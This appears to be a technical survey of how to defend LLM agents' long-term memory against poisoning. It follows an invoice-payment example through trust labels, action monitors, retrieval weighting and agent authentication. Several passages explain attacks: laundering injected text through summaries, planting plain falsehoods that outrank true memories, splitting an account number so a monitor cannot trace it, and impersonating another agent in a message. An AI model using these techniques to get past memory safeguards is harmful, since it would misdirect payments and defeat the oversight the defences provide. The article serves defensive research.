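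An untrusted value can still gain authority if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the exact action. Sources are independent if they have different cryptographic identities and administrators and do not draw on the same data. A user's approval works once, and only for a particular tool, value and amount, so it is void if, for example, the account number later changes.

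### The Northfield payment, step by step

Suppose the company adopts this design, and the real Northfield sends its invoice. The Payment agent proposes to pay the new account. The monitor then works through Louck's algorithm:

1. It reads the value that matters for security from the proposed payment, here the new account number.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that support this value. It finds the supplier record, which inherited its label from the email. If it had found none, it would have allowed the payment.
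3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. The company's accounting system still lists the old account, and the bank's check of the account holder's name finds no match, so the count is zero. Any copies of the number in the agents' own notes add nothing, because they inherited the same label.
4. With two confirmations, it would have raised the tier of the supplier record and allowed the payment. Without them, it checks whether a user has freshly approved this payment to this account.
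5. Nobody has, so it refuses.

The refusal does not depend on recognising the email as fraudulent, so a payment after a genuine change of bank would also be refused. The accounting system would list the old account until someone updated it, and the company might have no second source. An employee would have to phone Northfield and approve the payment. As Louck's algorithm is written, that approval covers one payment and leaves the record's tier unchanged, so the next invoice would need another approval or two confirmations.

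### What Louck proved and measured

Louck wrote the design as a formal model that allowed at most three memories and two sessions and required two confirmations. A program checked all 3,270 states that the model could reach and found none in which an untrusted memory caused a consequential action without the required confirmations or approval. When authority depended on content, or on links that rewriting can remove, the program found a three-step failure: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. Removing the labels set when a memory is written also led to a failure.

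Because a check of three memories does not cover a store of thousands, Louck also tested an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no single step can break. The program confirmed this even for steps from states that the model never reaches. Louck extends the result by hand to any number of memories and sessions, but has not mechanised that part of the proof. Louck also assumes that an attacker cannot forge a channel label. The proof therefore supports the rule's logic, but a company still has to establish that its own software labels memories correctly.

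Louck then ran direct and laundered attacks on agents using eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the pooled results. Information-flow control, in the fourth row, restricts which data may influence which actions. The version tested works within one session and assumes that stored memory is clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two confirmations | Legitimate actions allowed automatically, without confirmation |
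|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's channel labels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck's design was tested against 192 attempts at the direct attack and 192 at each form of laundering, so the true success rate for each could be as high as about 2%. The design also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence. In a separate test on Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero across 96 episodes. The monitor is ordinary code outside the model, so the age of the models matters less than it would for a defence that relies on a model's judgement.

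The comparison with other defences needs more care, because Louck built a representative of each class instead of running the original systems. The conclusion about content scoring still looks solid. Louck varied the threshold of a language-model judge across its whole range, and the only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. Among the tested settings that allowed all legitimate actions, the strictest let through 26% of the attacks.

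The contrast over derivation links is narrower than the table suggests. Louck's version of MemLineage trusts a memory when no link survives, and the attack removes the link. In a further test, refusing such memories stopped attacks that laundered content through a summary, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and legitimate actions with unclear origins failed. Louck's own monitor also needs derivation information, because a summary can inherit a label only if the monitor can identify what went into it. The more important difference is between links that a model infers, which an attacker can influence, and links that code records as data passes through it. A version of MemLineage that counts everything in view as a source relies partly on recorded links, and would probably have done better against summaries than the version in the table.

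### Where the guarantee stops

Channel labels have to be correct, so each channel's identity has to be authenticated. Otherwise, an intruder could pose as the accounting system and get false data placed in a high trust tier. Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels on a similar design of their own. When 20% of the source information was missing, no attack succeeded, because the system treated unlabelled memories as untrusted, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. When 10% of user confirmations were forged, 9% of attacks succeeded. The company could therefore lose money through false labels, whereas missing labels would mainly slow its work.

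A correct label can also mislead, because it identifies who delivered the information, not who wrote it. If an employee copies the new account number from the email into a request to the Payment agent, the number arrives on the user's channel with the user's authority.

Requiring two sources limits the damage when one is compromised. In Louck's tests on three models, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source, but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Two compromised sources that shared data were equally dangerous if the monitor counted them separately, but harmless if it counted them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped an attacker who controlled two sources. For the invoice company, a credit agency and an accounting package that both copy bank details from the same supplier directory should count as one source.

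The second step of the algorithm is also harder than it looks. The monitor can read the account number exactly from the proposed payment, but must then work out which memories it came from. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, and Louck accepts that an attacker could evade the match by disguising the value. For example, an email might give the first half of an account number and a false invoice the second half, leaving the model to join them. If the monitor doesn't trace the complete number to an untrusted memory, it allows the payment. Louck proposes labelling individual values as they move through the system, but leaves this to future work.

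The design also doesn't prevent biased answers, because it controls only actions. The Payment agent could still tell an employee that Northfield's account has changed, and the employee could make the transfer by hand. Louck's monitor would show where the information came from, but this helps only if the employee reads it and draws the right conclusion.

Louck's threat model excludes memory shared between agents, which is the most important limit for the invoice system. Xu, Xiao and colleagues also tested single agents. The rules should carry over if one monitor handles every write by all three agents, because it can then keep the email's label on the supplier record whichever agent saves it. This is an inference that nobody has tested here. Without a common monitor, the Payment agent's side has to decide how to label what other agents write. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system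 that treats all such writes as untrusted. This is safe, but it would put the Records agent's carefully checked supplier details in the same trust tier as a stranger's email. Memory labels also do not protect the user's own requests within a session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent could still act on a replayed or incomplete set of those instructions.

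### The cost of inherited distrust

If derived memories inherit distrust, a note is labelled untrusted when anything it draws on is untrusted, and it cannot lose that label by itself. The Records agent might write a monthly summary from forty signed contracts and one untrusted email, and the whole summary becomes untrusted. If it consults that summary while writing the next one, the next one becomes untrusted too. After a few months, most of the agent's notes may not be trusted enough to support a payment, a problem security researchers call label creep.

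Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how a restrictive label spreads through groups of agents. Some tool calls introduced the label, any agent that received labelled data kept the label, and no mechanism removed it. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran while the agent carried it. The simulation used no language models, and its labels stood for sensitive data, but an "untrusted" label spreads by the same rule.

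Direct links between agents reduced the label's spread, because agents no longer picked it up from messages they only relayed. When 4 of 20 tool calls introduced the label, sending messages through a central coordinator affected about 5 percentage points more calls than direct links did. Using more agents also helped, since each has its own memory to keep free of the label, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the label-introducing tools in a few agents also reduced the loss of usefulness, which supports letting only a Reader agent open emails. Even the best layout lost some usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

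Labelling each memory separately is another way to keep more of them usable. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), giving a whole session the label of its least trusted input makes most of the resulting memory unusable. The paper proposes splitting the conversation into segments with known sources, finding which segments support each new memory, and labelling the memory accordingly. The company could then trust a note about Northfield's delivery address, taken from a contract, even if the agent read a suspicious email in the same session.

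Ouyang and Hou applied a similar idea to individual parts of an action. They set up 13 legitimate actions that an agent proposed with both trusted and untrusted text in view. Treating everything in view as untrusted blocked all 13. Checking the source of each part separately, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment, allowed nine, in some cases by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. It still blocked every value that the attacker supplied.

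These methods depend on knowing which inputs a model used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate this from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier ones. They calibrated the tool on labelled examples to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected an output. At that setting, it correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no effect, depending on the model. When they used it to control an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

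That is useful, but it may not change much overall. In the programs that Xu, Li and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output. If the Records agent's work is similar, most of its summaries carry the label because the emails did influence them, and better measurement will not remove it. The 1% miss rate is also an average over ordinary cases that resemble the calibration data. An attacker who looks for inputs that the tool overlooks could get past it more than 1% of the time, and each miss would wrongly remove the label from a memory.

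How much the invoice company loses by treating its agents' notes as untrusted depends mainly on what the agents use them for. An untrusted summary of Northfield's correspondence can still help an agent find an old invoice. The lack of trust matters only when something in the summary would determine an action. For payments, the company can keep those few values, such as account numbers, in separate records with their own trust tiers.

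### Who may raise a tier

Because labels accumulate, every workable scheme needs someone or something that can raise a tier. The agent that wrote the memory is a poor choice, because an attacker may be steering it. In the system described in *Utility Under Attack*, a program that saves a memory can give it a lower tier than its own but never a higher one. The tier there shows where a memory came from, not whether it is true. An untrusted email may be accurate, and a trusted employee may mistype an account number.

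A memory raised to a higher tier should also be trusted only for a limited purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an established practice called endorsement, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one defined use. After an employee checked Northfield's new account number by phone, the company could endorse that number for paying Northfield. The rest of the email, including a request to shorten the payment terms, would stay untrusted.

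Promoting memories automatically saves expensive staff time, but counting how often a claim appears does not work when the notes share an origin, such as one email or one misleading prompt. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether repeated observations are independent before it promotes a memory. In a stress test, human reviewers examined 133 candidate memories and found none safe to promote automatically, including the 11 that the tool had approved. This result is discouraging for software that has to infer independence from the agents' own records. Louck's requirement is easier to check because the company names the independent sources in advance, though Louck did not measure how often a routine action has two such sources.

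When they do not exist, the decision falls to a person. *PerMIT* (2026) gives that decision a more lasting effect than Louck does. When a user confirms an item, the system creates a new, endorsed memory and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. The invoice company would then have to check Northfield's new account only once, whereas under Louck's single-use approval an employee would have to check it every month. But after a mistaken confirmation, every later payment would go to the wrong account.

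Both designs rely on users reading what they approve. *PerMIT* explicitly assumes that someone who accepts a page of items has considered each value separately. An employee with sixty supplier changes to confirm may not do that, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues note that their tests did not cover fatigue from repeated confirmations. The company can reduce the burden by asking for confirmation only when a value can redirect money, and by showing the old account number, the new one and the email the change came from.

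## What should a low trust tier prevent?

Labelling the Northfield entry "untrusted" has no effect unless software acts on the label. The software can refuse to save untrusted content, rank it below trusted entries when an agent searches the store, or cap the share of search results it may fill. It can also let agents read the entry but stop them from basing a consequential action on it, as Louck's monitor does.

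Many untrusted entries are true and useful, such as an email from Northfield saying a delivery will be late. The company therefore has to consider what each of these effects does to true entries as well as to lies.

### Refusing to save an entry

The bluntest rule is to refuse everything from an untrusted channel. When Gao and colleagues blocked all new memories, their agents could handle almost no genuine updates. A rule limited to email would block fewer genuine updates in general, but the invoice company gets most of its genuine news about suppliers by email.

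A common alternative is to read the content and refuse only what looks hostile. Torres and colleagues tested two existing prompt injection detectors on their poisoned emails. A model trained to detect injections caught none. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated a falsehood as fact or made a polite request. Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

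Torres and colleagues then wrote three policies of their own for deciding what to save. The middle one can save a false fact even though it considers the source. A language model scores the origin of each candidate memory from 0 to 1, with 0.2 for an untrusted email. It also gives the memory's type a risk score, with 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Ordinary code multiplies the type score by one minus the origin score and refuses the memory if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction in a stranger's email scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy refuses it. The Northfield account number scores at most 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and would pass this check regardless of the sender. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy still admitted at least 70% of the politely worded attacks.

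The strictest policy screens memories by whether they could change the agent's behaviour, where they came from, whether they contradict other memories and whether anyone could verify them. It admitted 15% of attacks on average with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. The agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before, including tasks that depended on changed deadlines. These are good results, although the attackers did not know about the defence. But a genuine change of bank account would look suspicious for the same reasons as the fraud, since it also comes from outside, redirects money and contradicts the record.

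Filters at this stage also have to judge an entry before its effect is visible. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference so that the agent forwards all later invoices to an outside address. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that filters admit some records that become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together or when a later event triggers them.

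### The cost of screening ordinary traffic

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a screen's false alarms matter even if nobody attacks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured them on five long conversations and 255 questions, with three runs for each defence. One defence used a language model to check each message before the agent saved it, and blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%). Another checked memories at retrieval and dropped 2.2% of them. Because it checked ten memories for every question, it withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 of these drops found a reason in the content to drop the memory in only two cases.

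Neither check detectably reduced accuracy. The estimated change for the check at retrieval was +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), so a small loss remains possible. The check at writing added only 1.5% more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and the check at retrieval added 3.0%. Bhowmik suggests that the check at retrieval fired more often because it received each memory as a short extract without the original message, and evaluated it again every time it was retrieved. The two checks also used different prompts, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

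Bhowmik also tested a rule that refuses anything that did not come from the user. The rule never fired because every message in the data counted as coming from the user, so the study gives no estimate of what the invoice company would lose by refusing everything from email.

An agent can also reduce risk by saving less information overall. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, had each of 11 models rank pieces of information by likely usefulness, then varied how far down the ranking the agent saved. When it saved less than 30%, attacks almost never worked, but the agent made only about 15% to 20% of decisions correctly even without an attack. Saving up to half raised that accuracy to between 20% and 42%, and attack success generally stayed below 10%. When the agent saved everything, attacks succeeded 37% to 64% of the time.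 A company could use measurements like these to choose how much to save, but it would have to make them on its own work.

### 360 plain falsehoods

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, is the most direct test of screening against false claims that contain no instructions. It uses Aegis Memory, Quantify Labs' own open-source memory system, and most of its findings are unfavourable to the product.

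Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a standard benchmark in which the answer to each question is in about fifty sessions of chat history. For each question, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it, reusing the question's key words. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store. The system retrieved 15 memories per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those alone or said they did not contain the answer.

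Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted memory ranked first for every question, and planted memories filled three of the fifteen places in the retrieved context (20%), so the system retrieved every false memory the attacker had written for the question. The 1.2% figure makes the attack sound more scattered than it was, because the attacker targeted all 120 questions. The experiment did not test questions the attacker had failed to anticipate. In the invoice system, however, an attacker can easily anticipate the question, because the Payment agent needs Northfield's account number whenever it pays Northfield.

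Aegis screens new memories in four stages: format checks, a search for secrets such as passwords, a search for fixed patterns typical of injections, and an optional language-model classifier. This screening refused none of the 360 lies, and Karunanidhi describes them as passing unflagged too. Refusals alone could understate what the screening detected, because the default settings listed on the project's page, Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, flag suspected injections instead of refusing them. Those settings also leave the classifier off.

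The screen works on the attacks it was built for. With its classifier on, it caught 83% of a set of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Two other detectors wrongly flagged 42.8% of the same sentences. Without the classifier, the screen caught 62% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The paper's abstract pairs that 1.5% with the 83%, although the two figures come from different versions of the screen.

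Karunanidhi argues that no better screen would have caught the lies, because nothing in the wording shows whether "15 playlists" or "20 playlists" is true. A screen would need to have the correct number already. This argument is convincing for a screen that checks only the new text, but a store often holds the true value as well. Zang and colleagues tested a rule that quarantines a new record, keeping it out of later searches, if its numbers conflict with a trusted record. The false Northfield account would trigger that rule. Across the policies they compared, changing how the system handles such records could shift attack success substantially with almost no change in usefulness, though the size and direction of the shift depended on the policy. A genuine new account would also trigger the rule, so a conflict is a good reason to phone Northfield but doesn't show which number is right.

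### How much should trust count in a search?

If the lies get into the store, the next defence is to rank them low. Aegis retrieves more memories than it needs and orders them by a weighted sum:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + three other terms

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is a fixed number for each tier: 0 for untrusted content, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system. The other terms reflect how useful the memory has been, its age and other provenance data.

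Suppose an untrusted lie competes with a true internal memory, and the two are equal on the other terms. The true memory gains *w*ₜ × 0.7 from trust, and the lie gains nothing. The lie ranks higher only if its lead in similarity, multiplied by *w*ₛ, is greater than *w*ₜ × 0.7. Dividing both sides by *w*ₛ gives the margin, the largest lead in similarity that trust can overcome:

margin = *w*ₜ × 0.7 / *w*ₛ

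The planted memories scored 0.32 higher than the true ones because they repeated the questions' wording. Karunanidhi compared that lead with the margin under Aegis's default weights and under a second pair of weights that gave trust more influence.

| | Trust ignored | Shipped weights | Raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust weight | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Similarity weight | Not applicable | 0.60 | 0.45 |
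| Margin | 0 | 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 | 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544 |
| Can the lie's lead of 0.32 beat it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Questions where a lie ranked first | 100% | 87% | 2% |
| Lies as a share of retrieved context | 20.0% | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |

The shipped weights produced two more correct answers out of 120, a gain indistinguishable from chance. Raising the trust weight recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the attack. It usually ranked a trusted memory first, but the answering model still received an average of 1.3 false memories per question.

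### When true statements are untrusted

In that test, only the lies were labelled untrusted, so the label identified them perfectly. Because a real inbox mixes true and false statements, Karunanidhi built two more stores.

In the first, about 19% of the memories were harmless but untrusted and another 1.2% were the attacker's lies, so roughly 94% of the untrusted content was harmless. Raising the trust weight still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. However, none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so hiding them did no harm. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper bound, and adds that hiding them also removed distractions. That may not fully explain why the same weights did so much better here than in the original test, because the clean store also contained the distractions and still scored 0.850.

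The other store had no lies, but the memories containing the true answers were untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 when the ranking ignored trust. With the raised trust weight, accuracy was 0.042, and the system retrieved no memories containing the answer for any of the 120 questions.

The formula explains the collapse. At the raised setting, an untrusted memory loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, and a perfect similarity of 1 adds only 0.45. Any trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.456 therefore outranks every untrusted one. Each store held about 250 exchanges on related subjects, so enough trusted memories exceeded that threshold to fill all fifteen places.

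Few real stores would have every answer in the lowest tier. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a company with 10% of its answers in untrusted memories would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. An attacker could also exploit the ranking by getting a true statement labelled untrusted, so that agents stop finding it. Even without an attacker, the Payment agent might never see an email from Northfield warning that an invoice contained a mistake.

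### Is there a weight that works?

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable for this kind of score and the similarities measured, because any weight strong enough to resist the attacker would also exclude all untrusted content. But the experiments covered only two non-zero settings, which differed in both weights. With a similarity weight of 0.60, for example, a trust weight of 0.28 would give a margin of 0.327, just above the attacker's lead. Nobody measured accuracy at that setting. A true untrusted memory would still appear if its similarity exceeded that of the fifteenth-best trusted memory by more than 0.327, and how often that happens depends on the store.

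If the true answer and the lie are both untrusted, they lose the same number of points. The lie is more similar to the question, so it ranks higher at every trust weight, and any setting that lets the true answer into the results lets the lie in first. Consistent with this, when Zang and colleagues gave helpful and hostile memories the same chance of retrieval, raising that chance increased both usefulness and attack success.

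An intermediate weight might therefore protect trusted answers and spare some untrusted ones, but it could not separate truth from falsehood within the untrusted tier. It would also be fragile, because Karunanidhi's lies came from a single untuned attempt, and an attacker who tested different wordings could probably raise the lead from 0.32 to above the 0.327 margin. The evidence is enough to advise against relying on such a weight, though it does not prove that every setting fails.

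### Would a cap do better?

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a limit on how much of the retrieved context untrusted memories may fill. False untrusted memories could not exceed the limit however closely they matched the question, and true ones would still have some room. Karunanidhi neither built nor tested this. In the store where every answer was untrusted, reserving a few places for untrusted memories would probably have recovered many of the lost answers.

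A cap on untrusted memories looks less promising during an attack. The lies in the original test filled 20% of the context, so a 20% cap would have removed none of them. A cap of one place in fifteen would still admit the attacker's best-matching lie, and would exclude any true untrusted memory that was less similar. The results at the raised trust weight are not encouraging either, since accuracy was only 0.475 with an average of 1.3 lies in the context.

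A cap might work better alongside a method that tolerates a few poisoned texts. *PRA-RAG* (2026) selects the most robust subset of the retrieved texts before a model answers, which requires extra computation and slows replies. It works only while the number of poisoned texts stays below a threshold, which a cap could help ensure. Nobody has tested the combination on agent memory.

The harm a false memory can do depends largely on the kind of question. An agent judging whether Northfield usually delivers on time can weigh a dozen memories, so a single false memory may not matter. But paying Northfield requires one account number, and a false entry within the cap could be enough to misdirect the payment.

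### A study where a penalty worked

A study of memory on small devices seems to contradict Karunanidhi's conclusion. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a system called CURATOR for agents on hardware such as robot controllers, which have little memory and energy to spare. It scores each entry like this:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size

Value estimates how much an entry will help with future tasks. Harm combines the risk that the entry fits one past task too narrowly with a provenance risk, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. CURATOR keeps the highest-scoring entries until the memory is full, and accepts an entry from another agent only if its score passes a threshold.

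With four poisoned entries in each run, attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the system kept everything and never succeeded with CURATOR. Removing the provenance term brought attack success back to 75% but barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks (from 0.605 to 0.604). On physical devices that exchanged memories over a wireless link, attacks passed from one agent to another succeeded about 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 66% when the devices shared everything.

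Wu and colleagues also varied λ. Attack success fell from 79% at λ = 0 to 0% once λ reached 1. Accuracy peaked near λ = 1 and declined only above λ = 4. CURATOR therefore had a wide range of usable settings, even though it subtracts a penalty from a score much as Aegis does.

Aegis and CURATOR differ mainly in what their penalties measure. Aegis's trust term depends only on the tier, so every untrusted memory gets the same penalty. CURATOR's provenance term also depends on whether an entry resembles an instruction and how often it has reinforced itself across sessions. A genuine entry from another agent has the same outside origin as a poisoned one, but it scores low on those two signs and is accepted. CURATOR also applies its threshold before accepting an entry, so a poisoned entry that fails the test is never a candidate in a search.

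CURATOR's success may not carry over to the Northfield email. Wu and colleagues modelled their poison on published attacks, and they say CURATOR rejected poisoned entries partly because they looked like instructions. A plain statement that Northfield has a new account would not look like an instruction, and they did not test that kind of lie on its own. The defence was also weaker when poisoned entries were forged to look like the agent's own work. With fifteen such entries in the store, the attack success rate reached 30%.

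The two studies are compatible. A penalty can work when the system can measure a difference between hostile and harmless entries in the same tier. If the only difference is that one statement is false, changing the weight will not help.

### Readable but barred from actions

The remaining option is a gate on actions, like Louck's. The agent can use Northfield's email to explain a late delivery, but not to choose where to send money.

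Ouyang and Hou tested such a gate on six banking tasks. In a setup they deliberately made vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six tasks without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In the ordinary setup, only one attack in six succeeded without a defence, because the model resisted the rest. The test supports the gate as protection for when a model fails to resist an attack, but six tasks are too few to show how often a company would need it.

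### Which failure is easiest to live with?

All four effects can fail, in different ways. The table shows what to expect from each when the untrusted entry is false and when it is true.

| Effect of a low tier | If the entry is false | If the entry is true |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal at writing | A wrong answer, if a plain lie passes the screen | A missing answer, because the store never receives the entry |
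| Lower rank in retrieval | A wrong answer, if the trust weight is too small | A missing answer, if the weight is too large |
| Cap on retrieved context | A wrong answer is still possible from the permitted places | A missing answer, if other untrusted entries fill those places |
| Ban on driving actions | A wrong answer in conversation, but a blocked action | A blocked action or a request for human approval |

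A missing answer is often safer than a wrong one. When Karunanidhi's system could not find the true answers, the model reported this in 96% of its replies. But this safety depends on the store having no older answer to return. If Northfield really changes banks and the store refuses or hides the update, the Payment agent finds the old account number, detects nothing wrong and pays the old account.

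Blocked actions and approval requests are easier to notice, and they come before any money moves. For the invoice company, the best main use of a low tier is therefore to ban actions. Screening memories when they are written is an easy way to remove obvious instructions as well. The company should keep supplier emails searchable without penalising them heavily in search, because the agents need them and the ban already covers payments.

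A ban would do little for an agent that only answers employees' questions about suppliers, because it covers only actions. For that agent, the company would have to choose how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for fewer missing ones. It could reduce both only by checking important facts against a source outside the store.

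## How should agents prove their identity to one another?

A ban on basing payments on untrusted memories works only if the memories are labelled correctly, and a channel label can be wrong if one agent can pose as another. The company therefore needs to authenticate messages, which means establishing which agent or service sent them.

The weakest way for an agent to prove its identity is to write its name in the message. Suppose a hidden line in an email makes the Reader agent tell the Payment agent, "From the Records agent: I have checked Northfield's new account by phone." The Payment agent's model receives the name and the claim as one run of text and can't tell this message from a genuine one. Ordinary code that lets only the Records agent change supplier details also fails if it reads the sender's name from the message.

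The sender's name has to come from something the Reader agent's model cannot write. If all three agents run inside one program, that program can track which agent produced each message and attach the right name. Cryptography is necessary when messages travel between machines or companies, or when the receiver cannot rely on the software that relays them.

### From shared secrets to bound tokens

The simplest improvement is a shared secret. The Records agent's software attaches an API key to each message, and the Payment agent's software compares it with its own copy. A key used this way is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that such credentials do not prove identity and often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. If all three agents share one key, the Reader agent can still pose as the Records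 agent. A separate key for each pair of agents prevents this, but three agents need three keys and fifty need 1,225.

A safer version keeps the secret out of the message. The sender combines the secret with the text to compute a short code, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. An eavesdropper never sees the secret, and any change to the account number makes the check fail. But because both sides hold the same secret, the Payment agent could forge a message from the Records agent, so the code cannot prove which of them approved an account if this is later disputed.

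Agents can use digital signatures to prove who sent a message. The Records agent's software signs each message with a private key that no other agent has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The text should include the recipient, the time and a number used only once, or an attacker could resend last month's genuine approval. The signature stays with the message when another agent relays it or a database stores it, so an auditor can check it months later. The private key has to stay out of the model's reach, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal it.

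Mutual TLS authenticates a connection rather than a message. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Usually only the website proves its identity, using a certificate in which an issuer links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, and TLS encrypts everything they then exchange. These protections apply only between the two directly connected programs. If a coordinating program relays the Records agent's message, the Payment agent has authenticated only the coordinator, and nothing in the stored message proves who wrote it.

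Signatures and mutual TLS both require each agent to obtain a key safely, and a long-lived key in a configuration file is easy to steal. SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived identities, deals with this problem. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) and *AI Identity* (2026) describe how SPIRE, its reference implementation, issues them. For the Records agent, the steps would be:

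1. An operator registers a name for the agent, such as spiffe://company/agents/records, and the characteristics a process must have to receive it.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document from the cloud provider or a security chip.
3. The Records agent's process asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password.
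4. The helper asks the operating system or container platform about the process, including which account runs it and which software image it came from.
5. If the answers match the registration, the process receives an identity document signed by the server, which it can use for mutual TLS or as a token.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these documents can be valid for only minutes. The software renews them automatically. They prove that a process with the registered characteristics is running on a known machine, so a rogue process on the same machine cannot get the Records agent's identity just by asking for it. But the checks do not cover what the agent has read or remembered, so a Records agent with a poisoned memory would pass. They also identify processes, not agents, so three agents inside one process would look the same. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*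 (2026) recommends running every agent under its own service account, which would let SPIRE tell them apart.

Some services, such as a bank's, may expect tokens. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token much less useful by tying it to a key. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. With each request, the agent's software signs a short proof that identifies the request and the time, which a thief who copied only the token cannot do. The bank's server then checks that the key used for the proof matches the fingerprint.

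In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it. He also warns against leaving a refresh token beside a short-lived one. A refresh token can obtain new tokens, so a thief who finds it has a long-lived secret.

| Method | What an attacker needs to pose as the Records agent | What the company has to maintain |
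|---|---|---|
| Name in the message | The ability to write a message | Nothing |
| Shared secret | A copy from any agent, file or log that holds it | A secret for each pair of agents, and a way to replace it |
| Signed messages | The private key, or control of the software that signs | Private keys, a trusted list of public keys, and protection against resent messages |
| Mutual TLS | The private key and certificate, or control of a relay | Certificates for every agent, and their renewal |
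| Short-lived workload identity | Control of the agent's process or machine, or a stolen identity that has not expired | An issuing server, a helper on every machine, and a register of agents |
| Token bound to its holder | The token and the private key, or control of the agent | Keys for each agent, and services that check the proof |

For three agents on the company's own machines, short-lived identities with mutual TLS are a sensible default. The Records agent should also sign changes to supplier accounts, because someone may need to verify those changes later. A company with one small server may find SPIRE excessive and instead let the program that runs the agents attach their names to their messages.

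### What should have an identity?

The company also has to decide what each name refers to. Letting an agent use an employee's login is a poor choice. Thakker rules it out because the logs then don't show whether the agent or the employee acted, and the agent gets all of the employee's access.

An agent's own identity can refer to its model, its role, a running copy or a single task. The table assumes that the company runs five copies of each agent, all on the same model, and handles 200 invoices a day, each involving all three agents.

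| Identity for each | What the log identifies after a false payment | What revoking the identity stops | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model that all three agents use | Every agent in the system | 1 |
| Role | The Payment agent, but not which copy | All five copies of the Payment agent | 3 |
| Running copy | The copy that sent the money | That copy, while the other four continue | 15 at a time |
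| Task | One copy's work on one invoice | That piece of work | 600 a day |

Finer identities make it easier to find and stop the right agent, but the number of identities grows quickly when agents start other agents. If the Records agent started four helpers for an invoice, and each helper started four more, that invoice would involve 21 identities. The system would also have to record which agent started each helper, or the log would fill with names that nobody could trace. Large organisations already struggle with this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys by the security company CyberArk in which a typical enterprise has several dozen machine identities for every human one.

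Another limit is that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly, according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol. The paper accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than its own protocol for stable programs inside one cluster of machines, and notes that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production. The invoice agents are stable programs, so the delay matters little until they start creating helpers.

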